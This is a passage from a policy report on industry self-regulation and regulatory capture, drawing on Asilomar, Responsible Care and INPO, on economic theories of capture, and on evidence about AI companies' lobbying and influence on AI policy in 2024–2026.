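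King and Lenox also give the case against letting an industry write its own rules. A firm that cuts corners keeps the savings and still benefits from the industry's good reputation, so careless firms may join to hide their poor practices. Membership can then make good and bad firms look alike to outsiders.

### Recombinant DNA: from a moratorium to federal guidelines

By 1973 biologists could join DNA from different organisms to make what they called recombinant DNA. Participants at a conference that June asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and Berg formed a committee. In July 1974 the committee asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, including those that would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance and those that used DNA from animal viruses. The committee could not compel anyone, but researchers observed the moratorium.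 Peterson describes a supplier that shipped DNA-cutting enzymes with a printed notice telling buyers not to use them for the postponed work. In Britain, the Medical Research Council effectively banned the same experiments.

The committee also called for an international conference, which met in February 1975 at Asilomar, California. In their *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues count 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 from the news media. The organisers had invited only people chosen by the session chairmen, people doing or planning recombinant DNA research, and experts on its hazards. In *The Law-Science Interface in Public Policy Decisionmaking*, Green, a law professor, recalls being one of five nonscientists invited, presumably not counting the journalists. The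 organisers also invited Jonathan Beckwith, a Harvard microbiologist and member of the radical group Science for the People. When Beckwith could not come, they turned down the younger member he suggested because they wanted senior scientists.

Participants disagreed sharply about the dangers until somebody proposed sorting experiments by risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) matched four levels of risk with four levels of containment. At the lowest level, researchers had to wear laboratory coats and could not eat or smoke in the laboratory. The highest level required airlocks, showers on the way out, and bacteria that could not grow outside the laboratory. Participants also agreed to defer some experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. These rules were expensive for the people who wrote them. Berg had already spent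 tens of thousands of dollars modifying his laboratory, and some of the experiments he wanted to do would have required more.

Fear of outside rules made the scientists more willing to accept these burdens. A lawyer told them that courts could hold them liable for harm and that the Department of Labor could regulate laboratories as workplaces, and Peterson thinks this strengthened support for required precautions. In *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, the historian Matthew Cobb (2025) writes that participants gave up the status quo because they expected federal regulation to be even harsher. *Trust in Science*, an article on the ethics of gene editing, quotes Berg's later recollection of a fear that public debate would bring "crippling restrictions".

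The Asilomar programme included a session on ethical and legal concerns, but the organisers confined the main debate to laboratory hazards. They set aside the question of whether anyone should do this research at all, and they left out biological weapons. This was a serious omission, because laboratory containment offers no protection against a government that intends to release the organism. Cobb explains that the recent Biological Weapons Convention seemed to have dealt with the matter. But the Soviet Union had just begun a secret weapons programme, and members of its Asilomar delegation were involved in it.

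Cobb also reports that Berg was horrified to learn, a few weeks before the meeting, that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco had secretly sought a patent on a key technique. Cobb argues that if this had become public at the time, the whole exercise would have looked like a way of getting rich.

The Asilomar recommendations were not legally binding. The organisers left a section on monitoring compliance out of the final statement because participants had not discussed it and it mainly concerned American institutions. They sent the academy a possible monitoring scheme separately. The National Institutes of Health, which funded recombinant DNA research, then asked a committee to turn the recommendations into guidelines. Many scientists thought the committee's mid-1975 draft weakened the Asilomar recommendations. Berg objected, 48 biologists signed a letter of protest, and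 the committee tightened the text in December.

The agency's director, Donald Fredrickson, then brought in outsiders, although some scientists opposed involving the public. Only four of his advisory committee's 20 members were scientists familiar with molecular biology. The others included a federal judge, two ethicists and two college students, and the agency invited groups such as the Sierra Club to take part. The agency issued the guidelines in June 1976, 16 months after Asilomar. They covered only its own staff and the researchers it funded, but the government later told the Food and Drug Administration to approve products made with recombinant DNA only if their developers had followed the guidelines.

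This record supports the claim that practitioners can act quickly. Congress considered several bills and passed none, though partly because scientists lobbied to keep the matter with the National Institutes of Health. The record is weaker evidence that the rules worked, because the danger may have been small from the start. Peterson reports no laboratory escapes after research resumed. Workshops in 1977 and 1978 generally concluded that the worst fears would not come true, so the agency relaxed the guidelines.

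Some developers did not want to write the rules themselves. In 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, added its own containment requirements after public hearings led mainly by a nine-member board that included seven ordinary citizens. According to *Asilomar Goes Underground*, a history of biotechnology around Boston, academics resented such local laws, but biotechnology firms and their investors welcomed them because the laws made regulation predictable.

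### Asilomar fifty years later

J. Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of science, is the best-known critic of the Asilomar model. He has long argued that the scientists kept control of the problem by defining it as one they were competent to solve, the containment of laboratory organisms. In an anniversary essay excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he grants that self-regulation may protect scientists' autonomy for a while but argues that it has ultimately created "reactive distrust".

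The omission of weapons supports Hurlbut's point about how the problem was defined. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the German and American debates, also supports it. It traces how public attention moved in the mid-1970s from the ethics of altering human beings to accidental releases and the regulation of research. A defender of the conference could reply that four days were enough to agree on containment but not on the future of human genetics. The claim about distrust is harder to test, because public trust in science depends on many things besides one conference.

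About 300 people attended an anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, including social scientists, artists, activists and members of Indigenous communities. This time they discussed biological weapons, along with AI and several other subjects. They later published 27 "entreaties", each of which needed support from only 10% of participants. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) argues that this was in one respect a step backward, because the scientists of 1975 committed themselves to limits that a public agency could turn into rules, whereas people who sign an entreaty only ask others to act. The comparison is a little unfair, since the 1975 meeting had one narrow question to settle.

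The microbiologist Michael Imperiale told Michigan Public (2025) that so few people did this work in 1975 that they could keep it "under control". He finds it hard to imagine that happening again now that the tools are cheap and widespread, and he no longer thinks researchers alone should decide how science proceeds.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Chemical companies are a harder test of self-regulation because there are far more of them, and they compete on cost. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Favourable opinion of the US industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The main trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 by requiring all its members to adopt Responsible Care.

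The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. King and Lenox note that the codes prescribed activities but not results. A company had to work on reducing waste, but it chose how much to cut and could comply by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress every year. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

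To see whether members became cleaner, King and Lenox used federal records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below the level they calculated as normal for its size and type.

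Companies that polluted heavily for their size and type were more likely to be members. In one statistical model, members then improved more slowly than non-members. In another, which accounted for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The estimate in that second model depended on the few companies that joined or left during the period, as membership grew only from 130 firms in 1990 to 160 in 1996. King and Lenox therefore hesitate to say that the programme made members worse, but they found no evidence that it made them better. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, non-members began to improve faster while members continued at about their old pace, and King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the firms outside it.

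Companies that choose to join may differ from the others in ways the records do not capture. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this by using factors that make a company more likely to join but do not directly change pollution at the plant they were studying. For example, local pressure over a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey gives the whole company more reason to join, but gives its Louisiana plant no direct reason to pollute less. The correction works only if methods Dow develops in New Jersey do not spread to Louisiana.

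An early draft of their study covered 2,735 plants and found no average improvement among members. In several calculations, members' toxic air pollution, relative to plant size, was 7% to 9% higher than at comparable plants. The final version, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. The average plant was cutting pollution by about 4% a year, so this increase equals roughly four years of progress. The size of the effect seems to depend on the data and method, but neither version found a benefit.

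The same two economists reached the opposite conclusion about accidents. They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents a year per 100 plants, which would still avert losses of about $180 million a year. The larger estimate assumes that regulatory pressure over pollution affected whether a firm joined but not how many accidents it had. That assumption is open to doubt because new equipment can reduce both pollution and accidents. Still, a code may plausibly work better against accidents than against pollution, because an explosion can destroy the company's own plant and kill its own workers, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people.

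King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to their criticism by citing a new management system and a security programme with outside verification. From 2005 the association required every member to obtain independent certification. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, a study of 1,460 facilities between 1995 and 2010, found that this had no statistically significant effect on accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected, but the result is a reason not to assume that an outside certifier will fix a weak programme.

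### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

Self-regulation has its best reputation in nuclear power. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and later that year the utilities that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO. The industry was already in trouble. *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis 2015), a talk by a former head of INPO, reports that utilities cancelled 97 of the 237 plants they had ordered between 1965 and 1978.

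INPO sends teams of experienced plant operators, some on loan from other utilities, to inspect every American nuclear plant. It grades each plant and shows the grades to the assembled chief executives, but not to the public. The utilities' mutual insurer considers the grades when setting premiums. Devanney, a blogger who thinks far more highly of INPO than of the public regulator, writes that it would be nearly impossible to get insurance for a plant outside INPO.

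Utilities also have a direct financial interest in one another's safety. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, they must all contribute if an accident at any plant causes more damage than that plant's own insurance covers. A second serious accident could turn the public and the government against the whole industry. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other* for this reason. He judged self-regulation a surprising success and gave much of the credit to peer pressure and a shared sense of professional duty.

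Rees also found that INPO depended on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors. King and Lenox quote him calling the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They report that INPO twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO had criticised the management for years with little effect. Its pressure helped to force out the company's leaders only after the commission closed the plant in 1987, having learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room.

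*Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, similarly concluded that the industry had not created INPO to replace the commission and that INPO had no legal authority over utilities. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group often critical of the industry, later opposed letting plants' self-assessments replace some of the commission's engineering inspections, which look for hidden defects that other routine checks could miss.

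INPO's contribution to the improvement in nuclear safety is difficult to measure. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that when almost every firm in an industry joins a programme at once, researchers have no outsiders to compare them with. The commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and utilities learned that a reliable plant earns more money. Through INPO, utilities told one another how to run a plant well, but these rules supplemented federal requirements, and the commission decided how safe a plant had to be to keep its licence.

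### When self-regulation works

| Condition | Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cost of one member's accident | Restrictions on the whole field | Damage to the industry's reputation | Damage to reputation, and shared liability |
| Number of members | A small research community | 130 to 160 firms out of about 1,500 | All US nuclear utilities |
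| Inspection | None during the moratorium; committees at research institutions from 1976 | Yearly self-assessment | Visits by experienced operators |
| Penalty | Loss of federal funding, from 1976 | Expulsion, never used | Higher premiums, embarrassment, referral to the regulator |
| State threat | Bills in Congress and local laws | Environmental law, but no regulator enforcing the codes | A regulator that can close a plant |

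The number of members affects whether an industry association needs penalties. Suppose a safety measure costs a company $1 million and saves its industry an expected $5 million in lost business, spread evenly over all the members. In an industry of four companies, a company that adopts the measure gets back $1.25 million, so it has reason to act alone. In an industry of 100, it gets back only $50,000 and loses $950,000, so the association needs a penalty. If its inspectors catch half of the companies that skip the measure, the fine has to be more than $1.9 million.

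Shared liability gives companies a reason to pay for inspections and to insist on penalties for carelessness. By itself, it does not prevent carelessness and may even encourage it, because the other companies share the cost. The leading AI developers are few, like the nuclear utilities, but no comparable law makes them pay for one another's accidents.

Competition also affects how well an industry can regulate itself. King and Lenox note that government regulation of the power industry reduced competition between nuclear utilities, which made it easier for them to help one another. Chemical companies were rivals, and antitrust law often limits the penalties that rivals may impose on each other. An industry may therefore need the government's help even to enforce rules that most of its members want. *Policing pollution*, an Australian Institute of Criminology study of Responsible Care, argues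 that most firms may comply voluntarily only if somebody coerces the few that would otherwise take advantage of them.

Three cases cannot show which of these conditions is indispensable, and several of the conditions occurred together at INPO. But public power mattered in both of the more successful cases. Andrew King concludes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, written for the Tuck School of Business, that effective programmes rely on impartial compliance checks and on either pressure from outside groups or the threat of government regulation. That threat is credible only if the government could carry it out. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had its own inspectors and the legal power to close a reactor, so a utility that ignored INPO had reason to fear the regulator. An industry that uses its influence to weaken its public regulator may therefore weaken its self-regulation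 too.

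## How does regulatory capture work?

An industry can weaken the agency that regulates it without breaking the law. Its firms may care more about a rule than anyone else does, know things that officials don't, or employ people whom officials admire and hope to join. A remedy for one of these routes to regulatory capture can make another worse.

### Concentrated stakes

Suppose a government proposes a safety rule that would cost five firms $100 million each and benefit 100 million people by $10 each. The public would gain $1 billion and the firms would lose $500 million, so the rule is worth having. But any one firm could spend $50 million on a campaign against it and still be $50 million better off if the campaign succeeded. Studying the rule and writing to a legislator would probably take a supporter more than $10 worth of time, and one letter would hardly affect the result. If one person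 in 1,000 donated the full $10, the supporters would raise only $1 million.

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler used this kind of imbalance to argue that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. According to ProMarket (2021), he drew on Mancur Olson's work on why small groups organise more easily than large ones. Stigler's article made the idea of capture famous, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that it never uses the phrase "regulatory capture".

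In Stigler's theory, industries give political parties votes and resources in return for favourable rules. A legislator who refuses favours to ten large industries gives all ten a reason to support an opponent, while the voters who benefit from the refusal may never hear about it.

Stigler thought that industries would usually rather have protection from competitors than cash, because newcomers would claim a share of any subsidy. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated US airlines, had not allowed any new major carriers since its creation in 1938. Stigler also studied state limits on truck weights in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to trucks. States tended to set higher limits where farmers owned more trucks, where roads were better, and where railways carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. He also expected larger and more urban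 occupations to obtain licensing laws earlier, but only nine of his 22 estimates were statistically significant, and he admitted that the results were not robust.

Sam Peltzman refined the theory in 1976. Officials who favour an industry gain its support but lose some support from consumers, so they stop when a further favour would lose them as much support as it gained. They therefore seldom give either side everything. In the example, an official might weaken the rule so that it cost each firm $60 million instead of $100 million and gave each person $6 instead of $10. Few people would notice the $4 difference.

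Publicity can change this calculation, and an industry can lose despite the advantage that concentrated stakes give it. In *Conclusion*, the last chapter of their 2014 edited book on capture, Moss and Carpenter recall that Congress passed the Superfund law on toxic waste in 1980 despite vehement opposition from the chemical industry. News of contamination at Love Canal, in New York State, had alarmed the public.

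### Paying to keep a secret

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, 1988) presents a model of capture based on information. A legislature pays a firm to produce something, but only the firm knows whether its technology is cheap or expensive to run. A regulatory agency sometimes finds out, and can then either prove what it found to the legislature or pretend to have found nothing, but it cannot invent evidence.

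In a simplified example with invented numbers, a firm can do the work for $80 million if it has efficient technology and $100 million if it doesn't. The legislature needs the work done and can't tell which technology the firm has, so it pays $100 million. An efficient firm keeps $20 million only because the legislature doesn't know its costs. Economists call this gain an informational rent.

An agency that proved the firm efficient would eliminate its $20 million rent, so the firm would spend up to that much to keep the agency quiet. Laffont and Tirole consider cash bribes uncommon. A firm is more likely to offer future jobs or friendly relationships, to refrain from criticising the agency in public, or to help politicians who have influence over the agency. These favours cost the firm more than they are worth to the officials. If a favour worth $1 to officials costs the firm $2, the firm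 can offer favours worth at most $10 million to them, so the legislature can outbid it by paying the agency slightly more than that for proof. In general, if the rent is *R* and a $1 favour costs the firm 1 + *λ* dollars, the legislature's reward must be at least *R*/(1 + *λ*).

The legislature can also reduce *R*, the firm's gain from secrecy, by reimbursing the firm's actual costs instead of paying a fixed price, but this gives the firm less reason to become efficient. The possibility of capture can therefore reduce efficiency even if no official ever accepts a favour.

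Laffont and Tirole argue, against Stigler, that a group's influence depends on more than what it would gain and how easily it can organise. In their model, a group has more power if it benefits from the legislature's ignorance, because the agency can hide evidence but cannot make it up. The model is about costs and prices, but it also suggests a problem for safety rules. If a developer's tests reveal a hazard, an official who learns of the result can help the developer by not reporting it.

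### Cultural capture

Officials may also favour an industry because they sincerely share its worldview. James Kwak calls this "cultural capture" in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014). He argues that regulators are more likely to adopt the opinions of people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status, and people they know socially.

Kwak's evidence for these tendencies comes mostly from experiments outside government. In one, researchers labelled some participants "stars", supposedly for their trivia quiz scores but in fact more or less at random. Other participants then offered the stars more money. In another, trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, although the army had assigned them at random.

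Kwak thinks similar tendencies helped banks before the financial crisis of 2007–2009. No US agency had consumer protection as its main task, so few people became bank regulators to protect consumers. Many regulators later worked for the industry. In 2010, staff setting up a new consumer agency visited a large financial institution. An official from an existing bank regulator told an executive there, "No, I'm one of you," after the executive mistook the official for one of the visitors.

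The experiments show that group loyalty and status can affect judgement, but not how much they affected bank regulation. Kwak accepts that cultural capture is usually impossible to prove, because officials can also give respectable reasons for their beliefs. For example, many economists and officials thought at the time that freer markets would make credit cheaper. Still, laws against bribery and an agency's formal independence do nothing about this kind of influence.

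### The revolving door

People often move between an agency and the industry it regulates, which is known as the revolving door. According to Chicago Booth, a watchdog group found that former staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, had filed 789 notices in five years that they would represent outside companies before the agency. The filings show how common the practice was, but not whether anyone did a favour or whether it changed any decision.

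In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) were able to observe regulators' decisions at the US patent office. Examiners there decide whether to grant patents, and many leave for better-paid work at the law firms that file applications for inventors. Within each technical speciality, the office assigns applications to examiners roughly at random, so an examiner cannot simply choose a favoured firm's easiest cases. Tabakovic and Wollmann linked about a million applications, decided between 2001 and 2016, to the examiners' later employers.

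Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them. The lower figure, a difference of about 8.5 percentage points, comes from the strictest comparison, which accounts for how lenient each examiner was and how successful each firm was in general.

There could be an innocent explanation, for example that examiners joined the firms whose work had impressed them. But the other results make this less likely:

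- Examiners were also more generous to other firms near their future employer, where they might have hoped to work. Firms in the same postal district received 6.2% to 11% more patents.
- The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners, and it weakened in recessions.
- Examiners who later left for law firms favoured firms near their old universities, while those who stayed at the patent office did not.
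- Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations in later patents, which suggests that the inventions were less important.

This is strong evidence that the prospect of a job affected examiners' decisions. It does not show that firms and examiners made deals, because, as Tabakovic and Wollmann note, an unspoken understanding would produce the same pattern. The examiners were also applying rules rather than writing them. The effect on rule-setters is harder to measure because they make far fewer comparable decisions.

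The revolving door may have different effects elsewhere. Earlier studies of bank examiners tended not to find evidence of capture, and one study found that law firms defending companies against the Securities and Exchange Commission hired the commission's tougher lawyers. An official can attract an employer by being skilled and strict as well as by being lenient. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore do not recommend a ban on later employment based on their results alone. A ban would deter some recruits, and examiners might work less hard without the hope of a private job.

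### Rules that are too strict and rules that are too weak

Capture can make rules stricter as well as weaker. Suppose a licence costs every firm $10 million a year. An established firm with $1 billion in sales would spend 1% of its revenue, but a newcomer with $20 million in sales would spend half. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two of Peltzman's later examples. Large drug companies can more easily afford to prove that a new drug is safe and effective than small ones can, and the cost of complying with the US banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to close or sell. Such rules may still do more good than harm, and a large firm can benefit from a rule it never wanted.

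In the introduction to *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Carpenter and Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for influence that weakens rules or their enforcement. They believe it has become more common than capture that keeps competitors out. Health, safety and environmental rules impose costs on many firms, so these firms can easily agree to ask for less regulation, whereas a barrier to newcomers helps some firms and hurts others. Debates about AI policy usually focus on such barriers, but most of the experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) were more worried about weak rules.

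The same firms may want both a weaker safety rule and a barrier to new competitors. In the earlier example, suppose the five firms first get the safety rule weakened, then persuade the government to require a licence that keeps newcomers out. The licence requirement costs the public $700 million in higher prices and lost choice. The firms receive $300 million of that as extra profit, and the other $400 million is waste.

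| Version of the rule | Five firms | 100 million people | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Original rule | −$500 million | +$1 billion | +$500 million |
| Weakened rule | −$300 million | +$600 million | +$300 million |
| Weakened rule with licence | $0 | −$100 million | −$100 million |

Carpenter and Moss would call the weakened rule "weak capture", because it is worse than the original but still better than no rule. With the licence added, it becomes "strong capture", and abolishing the rule would be an improvement. Stigler's followers often treated any capture as a reason to deregulate. If the firms had only weakened the rule, deregulation would make the public worse off. Even if they had also obtained the licence, removing the licence and restoring the original rule would be better than having no rule.

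### How to prove capture

Carpenter and Moss speak of capture only when regulation repeatedly favours an industry over the public and the industry's own intent and action are the cause. Someone who alleges capture should therefore do the following:

1. State what the public interest required, in a form that evidence or argument could show to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and toward what the industry wanted.
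3. Show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a substantial part of it.

Most accusations do not meet this standard. Many rely on the fact that an industry benefited, but nearly every rule benefits somebody. Others rely on motive. In a much-quoted 1892 letter, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney told a railway president that the new federal railway commission would come to see things the railways' way as it grew older. The letter is evidence of what one interested observer expected, but not of what the commission did.

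The public interest may also be unclear. In the 1990s, a Californian sued Citibank over credit card late fees. During the case, the bank's federal regulator proposed a rule supporting the bank's position, and the Supreme Court deferred to the regulator. This looks like capture, but Kwak notes that freeing banks from 50 different state limits could plausibly have made credit cheaper.

Historians and economists have sometimes changed their minds about whether an agency was captured after checking the records. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasting, and later writers blamed established stations that wanted to keep out competitors. Moss and Carpenter report that a closer study found no evidence of improper pressure from the stations. Every major interest group, including listeners and radio manufacturers, had supported the decision. Even without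 pressure from firms, politicians can make an agency lenient by giving it a duty to promote the industry.

Even the patent study may not fully meet the standard. It shows a shift in the firms' favour and gives a reasonable measure of the harm. But examiners who wanted jobs could have been lenient without any encouragement from the firms, and that would have harmed the public just as much.

Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real cases of capture, because firms have strong reasons to hide their influence. It is a good standard for accusing an industry or abolishing an agency. A legislature deciding how to appoint and fund a new regulator needs less proof, because it only has to judge which risks are worth guarding against.

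### Contact with industry as a source of knowledge

Regulators also learn from the firms they meet. Reiss (2012) argues in *The Benefits of Capture* that close contact with industry can help an agency do its job, and that whether it does is an empirical question. Thaw (2014) goes further in *Enlightened Regulatory Capture*, arguing that the usual view of capture is sometimes "exactly backwards".

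The political scientist Nolan McCarty, whose work Moss and Carpenter summarise, shows how a regulator trying to serve the public could appear captured. If an activity is so complex that only the firms understand it, a regulator may have to accept rules that favour them in return for information. Those rules may still serve the public better than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated.

The right remedy depends on whether officials are hiding evidence or lack expertise. If a single agency might conceal evidence to help a firm, a legislature could divide the work between two agencies, so the firm would have to win over both. But if the agency lacks expertise, dividing its staff could leave both halves more dependent on the industry. McCarty would instead have agencies train their own specialists and offer them careers that do not depend on the firms.

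### Giving public interest groups a seat

In *Tripartism* (1991), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite look for a way to keep the benefits of contact between regulators and firms while reducing the risk of capture. They observe that the conditions that help the two cooperate also make capture easier. For example, an inspector who has visited the same laboratory for years may overlook a small breach because the staff reported it promptly and fixed it. This may well make the laboratory safer, because the staff will report the next problem too. But the same relationship could lead the inspector to overlook a breach that nobody fixes. Replacing inspectors every year or removing their discretion would make harmful leniency less likely, but would also discourage the useful kind.

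Ayres and Braithwaite propose adding a public interest group, such as an environmental organisation or a trade union, to the relationship between the regulator and the firm. The group would see all the information the regulator sees, take part in its negotiations with the firm, and have the same right to take the firm to court. It could accept a sensible compromise or challenge a bad one. A firm that wanted to hide something would have to win over the group as well as the regulator. To make this harder, Ayres and Braithwaite would let other groups compete for the role.

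In the 1970s and 1980s, many US states relied on public advocates to represent consumers when regulators set electricity and telephone prices. Other programmes have paid the costs of consumer groups that take part in regulatory proceedings. This funding lets a group's staff study a rule that no individual with only $10 at stake would find worth studying.

*Self‐interest and responsive regulation* criticizes Ayres and Braithwaite for underestimating how many subtle ways interest groups can exert influence, and doubts that their proposal would make regulation serve the public better. A group may put its members or donors ahead of the wider public, for example by opposing a useful product because opposition attracts donations. Adding an opposing group does not necessarily restore balance, because in Laffont and Tirole's model the inefficiencies that two interest groups cause can add up instead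 of cancelling out.

Dual-use technology adds a difficulty because the information a group needs may itself be dangerous. For example, a group reviewing an experiment that made a virus more transmissible might need to see how the researchers did it. The government could limit access to a few members it had vetted, but it would then have considerable power over who represented the public.

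## Is AI policy being captured?

AI companies try to influence policy, and they have more money and technical knowledge than most of their opponents. That does not prove capture under Carpenter and Moss's standard, which also requires evidence that the companies' efforts moved policy away from the public interest. Critics disagree about whether the companies want strict rules that shut out rivals or want to stay unregulated.

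### What policy experts thought in 2024

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with specialists in US and European AI policy, including congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. None of them worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed them a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

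| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would let China win an AI race |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with legislators |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university laboratories that need the companies' computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Disclosing little about what data a model learned from |

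Most of the experts did not think US policy was already captured, although many worried about the industry's influence. The majority feared weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using policy to hold back competitors. One of them doubted that AI companies were trying to do this, because they had not yet turned their products into a successful business, but that reason is now out of date. Another thought regulatory barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars. That is still a fair point about the largest models, but not about smaller ones that a broad rule might cover.

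The sample was small, and Wei and colleagues found some of the experts through referrals. The list may have prompted people to name channels they would not have thought of themselves. No authority in the United States, Britain or the EU was yet enforcing a law on general-purpose AI, so the experts were mostly predicting. They also named 14 goals for regulation. Nearly all the experts wanted to prevent harm, but they agreed on little else, which makes it hard to say what a captured policy would have departed from.

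### Counting news reports

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 "mechanisms" of capture, from lobbying to hype about a product's abilities, and looked for them in 100 news articles. Of these, 25 came from a collection that researchers had compiled themselves, and 75 were Reuters reports published around four events: the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The team found 249 instances of the mechanisms. Only 11 articles, all from Reuters, contained none.

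The results depended heavily on how the team chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles the researchers collected themselves but only 3% of the Reuters reports. Neither figure estimates how often companies lobby, because journalists write about what is new or scandalous. Routine private meetings usually go unreported, while several articles may mention the same well-known official who took a job at an AI company.

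The labels also required a lot of judgement. Two people read each article separately and chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion. Some of the categories are very broad. A company's public complaint about unfair rules can count as an instance even if the rules are unfair. Breaking copyright or privacy law also counts, even though breaking a law doesn't change it.

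Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much capture occurs or whether the tactics affected policy. In the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, the team also accepts that it cannot draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of power. The team's call for policymakers to treat capture as an emergency therefore goes well beyond what a count of articles can support. The study is more useful as a catalogue of tactics to investigate. For example, it repeats an allegation that successive drafts of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI grew weaker until protections for human rights became optional. Comparing each draft with what companies had asked for would test for capture much better than counting articles about it.

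### What companies tell federal agencies

US agencies usually have to invite public comments before they issue a rule. One theory of capture is that companies overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can check. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, 2026) looked for signs of this in 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used language models to extract and help classify the sources that each comment cited.

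In comments of the same length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Businesses were not unusually likely to cite their own work. Thirty-eight commenters made 55% of all self-citations, and they included 13 civil society groups, ten businesses and nine universities.

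This is evidence against the theory that companies flood agencies with research, which came up in only one of the interviews by Wei and colleagues, but it doesn't show that companies lack influence. A firm can persuade an official without citing evidence if the official trusts it, and earlier research on other subjects found that business comments had a disproportionate effect on final rules. Tran and colleagues could not test for this because many of the proposals had not led to any regulation. They also left out reports that commenters attached separately, and their business category covers companies of all kinds, not just AI developers. Most importantly, counting citations cannot reveal whether a developer withheld test results, the kind of secrecy that makes capture possible in Laffont and Tirole's model.

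### Lobbying

Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most. Specialist AI companies spend less, but their budgets are growing quickly. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

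| Company | Federal lobbying, July–September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | $5.9 million |
| Nvidia | $2.15 million |
| Anthropic | $2.11 million |
| OpenAI | $1.53 million |

The figure for Meta comes from Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, and the others from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The figures cover lobbying on every subject, not only AI. They are not exactly comparable, because Nvidia used a different legal definition of lobbying than Anthropic and OpenAI did.

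Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal big tech spends more than 226000 per day* (2026) counts 324 lobbyists working for six large technology companies in the second quarter of 2026, or about three for every five members of Congress. Such numbers show that legislators hear from the companies a great deal, but not what the companies ask for. Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls and AI safety standards, among other things. OpenAI's discussed security tests for its most advanced models and antitrust protection for competitors that share information. It would be a mistake to treat all this spending as a single campaign against regulation.

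### The 2026 midterm elections

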